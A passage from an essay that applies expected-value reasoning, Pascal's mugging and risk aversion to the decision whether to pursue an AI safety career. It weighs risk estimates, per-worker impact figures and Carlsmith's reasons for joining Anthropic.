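Wilkinson also suggests that if everyone follows the policy, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, eight billion people could each take 1,000 such gambles and still have only a 0.08% chance of even one success. The suggestion would hold only with a far larger population, and Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers.

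### Combining moral perspectives

Todd doesn't want people to behave fanatically, so 80,000 Hours advises considering several perspectives, including different moral ones. Todd thinks this will usually rule out fanatical acts, especially those that harm others. This works well when the act is plainly harmful, because many moral views forbid killing or fraud whatever the possible reward. It works less well for Wilkinson's donor, who harms nobody by funding the research. The answer then depends on how much weight each perspective gets, and Todd doesn't explain in his article how to set those weights.

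An obvious way to handle uncertainty between moral theories is to use expected value again, weighting each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Baker shows that this can bring fanaticism back. Suppose a person is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory that gives option A a score of 10 and option B a score of 5. They have 0.001% confidence in a fanatical theory that gives A 5 and B 1,000,000. The expected score is about 10 for A and 15 for B, so by this method the person should choose B, despite being almost certain that A is right. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. If someone combines theories by expected utility and respects any ranking on which all the theories agree, the slightest confidence in a fanatical theory makes their own preferences fanatical.

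One of the two repairs Baker considers is to limit how much any theory's stakes can count. This can hide real differences. Someone who thinks two theories are about equally likely might ignore that one choice matters ten times as much as the other. They should also be somewhat unsure whether the limit is right, and if they weigh that doubt by expected value, the problem returns.

The other repair is to rescale the theories so that those a person finds equally likely have equal influence. Baker objects that a person torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of the duty to help the poor and Dudeism, a religion that teaches people to take it easy, would have to give them equal weight. Most people in that position would think they should give much more weight to helping the poor.

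Other methods avoid the calculation altogether. A person could act on the theory they find most likely. This stops an improbable theory from dictating their choice, but it hardly counts as considering several perspectives, and it doesn't help if their most likely theory is itself fanatical. Some philosophers hold that people should do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if they doubt it, but this gives no guidance to someone who doesn't know which theory is true.

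The method closest to 80,000 Hours' advice is a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates debate and bargain. Delegates with 0.001% of the seats can't win every vote by claiming that the stakes are enormous, but they might win a few small concessions. The other delegates might give up Pascal's wallet in return for something they cared about more, though they probably wouldn't agree to spend his whole life on the mugger's promise.

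Todd also reassures readers that such problems rarely arise in ordinary decisions. This seems right for most careers, since even a 1% chance of success is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. But Todd acknowledges that some people see the same structure in real attempts to do good. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger draws on research into existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Critics can also suspect that the case for working on AI safety has this structure.

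## What this means for choosing AI safety work

80,000 Hours makes its case for working on AI safety outside Todd's article on expected value, and has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025 it concentrated its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable mental work as well as people can. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that people could still influence the result because governments hadn't yet settled the laws. It described the change as a bet that might fail but was right in expectation. One reader objected that people drawn to other causes would lose a source of advice that nobody could quickly replace.

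In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (2026), the organisation puts AI problems first "by a considerable margin". It is worried about AI systems that seek power for their own ends, a few people gaining extreme power, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build. It doesn't take expected value calculations literally, but a rough one is still useful because it shows which assumptions the case for an AI safety career depends on.

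### How large the risk is

Informed people disagree widely about the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports that in 2021 Carlsmith asked reviewers of his work how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith himself estimated 5%, and later raised this to above 10%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 0.3%. After working through the arguments as a team, they gave a combined forecast of 1%. In a survey of AI researchers the same year, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

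More recent public figures are higher, though they come from individuals, not surveys. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

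80,000 Hours thinks recent progress in AI has probably raised the risk since the older surveys. In 2017, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a severe and possibly existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

Expected value calculations give high estimates a lot of influence. Someone who finds 0.3% and 10% equally believable should use the average, 5.15%, which is about half the pessimist's figure but 17 times the lower one. Averaging is reasonable if both estimates are equally good, but the highest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, as with the optimizer's curse.

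80,000 Hours argues that even a 1% chance of extinction should be taken very seriously. With 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That is a strong reason for the world to work on the problem, but a person choosing a career also needs to know how much they could reduce the risk.

### What one career adds

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), 80,000 Hours argues that helping with AI risk has a high expected value because the stakes are so high and the probabilities "aren't that low". This leaves out two of the four factors that determine the value of a career:

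expected lives saved = risk × share of the risk the field removes × worker's part of that × lives at stake

80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, up from about 300 in 2022. Suppose that 3,000 people do equal shares of the work and that a catastrophe would kill everyone alive. The two cases below use invented figures for the other factors.

| | Higher case | Lower case |
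|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 5% | 1% |
| Share of the risk the field removes | one tenth | one hundredth |
| Expected lives saved by the whole field | 40 million | 800,000 |
| Expected lives saved per worker | about 13,300 | about 270 |
| Chance that one worker's part prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 30 million |

Whether these are good results depends on what else the person could do. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, says GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. Someone who gives them $30,000 a year for 40 years would save about 400 lives. The AI safety career is 33 times better than this in the higher case and worse in the lower one, and the lower case doesn't require extreme scepticism. If the field removes a tenth of the risk, the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers alone would put the value of a career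 between 0.05 and about 205,000 lives.

The figures in the table are averages, but a newcomer should care about the difference one more person makes. This is probably smaller than the average, because the people already in the field have presumably started with the most promising work. If every doubling of the field, from one worker up to 3,000, removed the same amount of risk, the next person would add about an eighth of the average, or about 1,700 lives in the higher case and 33 in the lower one.

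Returns might not fall this fast. A research team can sometimes do what its members couldn't do separately, and one more person might complete the team. On the other hand, if a few exceptional people do most of the good, a typical worker will do much less than the average. The field is also growing. If it reaches 10,000 people and the total is still 40 million lives, the average drops to 4,000 per person.

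### Whether it is a Pascal's mugging

A common answer to critics who call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging is that the risk isn't tiny. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason about 1% and 10% chances all the time, and that about 1% of Americans are in prison.

Even when a disaster is likely, an appeal to help prevent it can be a Pascal's mugging, because your chance of making a difference may be tiny. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging, because handing over your wallet almost certainly won't make any difference. A reader who works in AI safety raised the same problem in a comment on the essay, saying that the risk from AI may be substantial even though a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

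The better reply is that one worker's chance of making the difference is small but not Pascalian. Even the lower estimate, 1 in 30 million, is more than 300 million times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. People already act on such chances. Pilots train for emergencies they will probably never face, and civil engineers check for faults that rarely bring down a building. Someone with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election has good reason to vote if the better government would be worth $500 to each of 20 million citizens, because the expected benefit to the public is $1,000.

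Small contributions also add up. In the higher case, if all 3,000 workers decided that a 1 in 600,000 chance was too small to bother with, the world would lose 40 million expected lives. Any large safety effort would look pointless if people divided it finely enough and judged each piece alone.

These replies show that a small chance of success is no reason to dismiss AI safety work, but not that the estimate is right. Engineers can estimate their odds from accident records and voters can use past elections, but the 1 in 600,000 comes from multiplying guesses. If it is a hundred times too high, the average worker in the higher case saves an expected 133 lives, and the donor does more good. That would be an ordinary mistake about the odds, which better evidence could correct.

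### Counting future generations

The calculation so far includes only people alive today. Todd points out that if humanity lasted another 100 million years, with one generation a century, there would be a million future generations. A war that killed 99% of people would then be far less bad than one that killed everybody, because civilisation could recover from the first. If each generation were as large as today's, the average worker in the lower case would save 270 million expected lives instead of 270.

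With stakes this large, an AI safety career would save more lives in expectation than the donor's 400 even if the worker had only a 1 in 20 trillion chance of preventing extinction. This makes the argument much closer to the mugger's, and someone who rejects fanaticism has reason to distrust it. The version that counts only the present generation is more modest, but it can fail if the risk is low or the work isn't very effective.

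Surviving AI also wouldn't guarantee 100 million more years. If humanity then faced a 1% risk of extinction each century, it would last about 100 more centuries on average. The multiplier would be about 100 instead of a million, and the lower case would come to about 27,000 lives. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, found that the value of reducing existential risk is astronomical only under a few select assumptions. Counting just the next few generations, it thinks such work is probably at most ten times as cost-effective as global health programmes.

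### When the work might do harm

All these figures assume the work helps. But safety research might make dangerous systems easier to sell, or reassure governments that should be worried. Suppose a job has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Only a fifth of the value remains (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), so the newcomer's 1,700 lives in the higher case fall to about 330, fewer than the donor saves. If harm is more likely than benefit, the expected value is negative. Counting future generations doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

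The chance of harm varies from job to job, and 80,000 Hours names AI companies as places where people can accidentally do a lot of harm. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic, an AI company, in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains why he left a large grant-making organisation to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI.

Carlsmith thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation, and he thinks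 this outweighs its part in speeding up the race between companies. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

He bases the decision on the effect of his own work at the company, which may differ from the company's overall effect. By default, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. A particular job can still be an exception. He treats whether taking such a job is morally permissible as a separate question, and thinks it is for at least some people he knows. Under 80,000 Hours' rule against harmful careers, that conclusion deserves more suspicion.

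Carlsmith also worries that his salary, shares and colleagues could distort his judgement. He agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he could write publicly without its approval, except about his work there, and he intends to stay financially able to leave. One commenter thought the post read as a full justification for not joining, and suggested he campaign for an international treaty instead.

The commenter's alternative matters because a job with positive expected value can still be the wrong choice if a better one is available. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about how the job compares with his alternatives, but he doesn't explain his thinking on this, so readers can check only his case that the job does some good. His strongest practical reason may be that he expects to learn a great deal there and says he will leave if he concludes it was a mistake.

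### If you care about making a difference yourself

Qureshi sympathises with people who fear that they will achieve little in AI safety when they could have done a great deal of good in something more certain. She answers that the world is better off if some people take the bet together. But being part of a group is much less reassuring here than when thousands of people pursue separate long shots. The outcomes of AI safety careers are highly correlated, because they all depend on whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can make it safe. In the higher case, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe would happen even without this work and a 4.5% chance that one happens despite it, so all 3,000 careers together have a 0.5% chance of preventing one.

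This weakens the case for risk neutrality that relies on luck averaging out. It doesn't weaken the argument from consistency or Carlsmith's point about what the people in danger would want. The average worker in the higher case gives everyone alive a 1 in 600,000 chance of being saved. The donor saves 400 people, so if nobody knew which 400, each person's chance would be 1 in 20 million, and everyone would prefer the AI safety work. But the donor mostly helps young children in poor countries, who would be better off with the donation.

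Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) examined what happens when people replace expected value with risk-averse rules. It compared donations to global health, animal welfare and two model projects for reducing existential risk. One of these projects had a higher expected value than the other but was more likely to do nothing or backfire.

The results depended on which risk people wanted to avoid. Those who most want to prevent the worst states of the world still have good reason to fund existential risk work, since extinction is one of those states. For people who dislike relying on uncertain probabilities, the riskier project lost much of its value, and at higher levels of aversion it became worse than doing nothing. For people who don't want their own money to be wasted or do harm, even slight aversion made the riskier project worse than doing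 nothing. The safer project was still better than doing nothing at slight aversion, but not at moderate aversion.

Even slight risk aversion can rule out donating to existential risk projects. Suppose you can either save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person gambles if the chance is above 1%. Rethink Priorities found that, under one of its rules, someone who insists on at least a 3% chance shouldn't donate to either existential risk project.

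One way to model this attitude is to raise the probability of success to a power before multiplying it by the lives at stake. A power of about 1.31 fits someone who insists on 3%. For that person, the worked estimate's higher case is worth only about as much as saving 200 people for certain, and the lower case about as much as saving one. The penalty grows as the probability shrinks, so a mild preference at ordinary odds becomes a very strong one at 1 in 600,000.

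*Better difference-making views* raises a good objection to risk aversion about the difference you make, which is that it can favour doing nothing, because almost every attempt to help could backfire in some way. Rethink Priorities now uses risk-averse rules alongside expected value, partly to find options that do well under both. In choosing a career, looking for such options favours jobs that are likely to have some effect and unlikely to do harm.

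### Choosing a role

80,000 Hours doesn't think everyone should work on AI. Qureshi claims that if you can find an AI role that really suits you, there is a very good chance it has the highest expected impact of your options. The estimate supports this emphasis on fit, because someone who does a job three times as well as the average worker removes three times as much risk, while someone in the wrong job may remove none.

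Todd made a similar case in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi. He wants more technical researchers, but says many organisations have more trouble finding people for management, hiring, accounting, communications and policy. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has about 30 projects that could be highly valuable but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. If that is typical, the next suitable person may add more than the steep diminishing returns in the worked example suggest.

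The choice also depends on when the crucial decisions about AI will be made and how soon a person can influence them. Todd describes futures ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date. A senior official can use their influence now. A new graduate who needs five years of training will have little effect if the crucial decisions come in three years, but could do a lot if they come in fifteen.

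He advises people who want to move into the field to read the main arguments, take an introductory course and decide whether they are better suited to research, communications and policy, or running organisations. He then suggests they ask people at the organisations they hope to join how their skills could help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. He also suggests completing a real piece of work to show employers. They will learn more about their likely contribution from the answers and the finished work than from dividing the field's total by 3,000.
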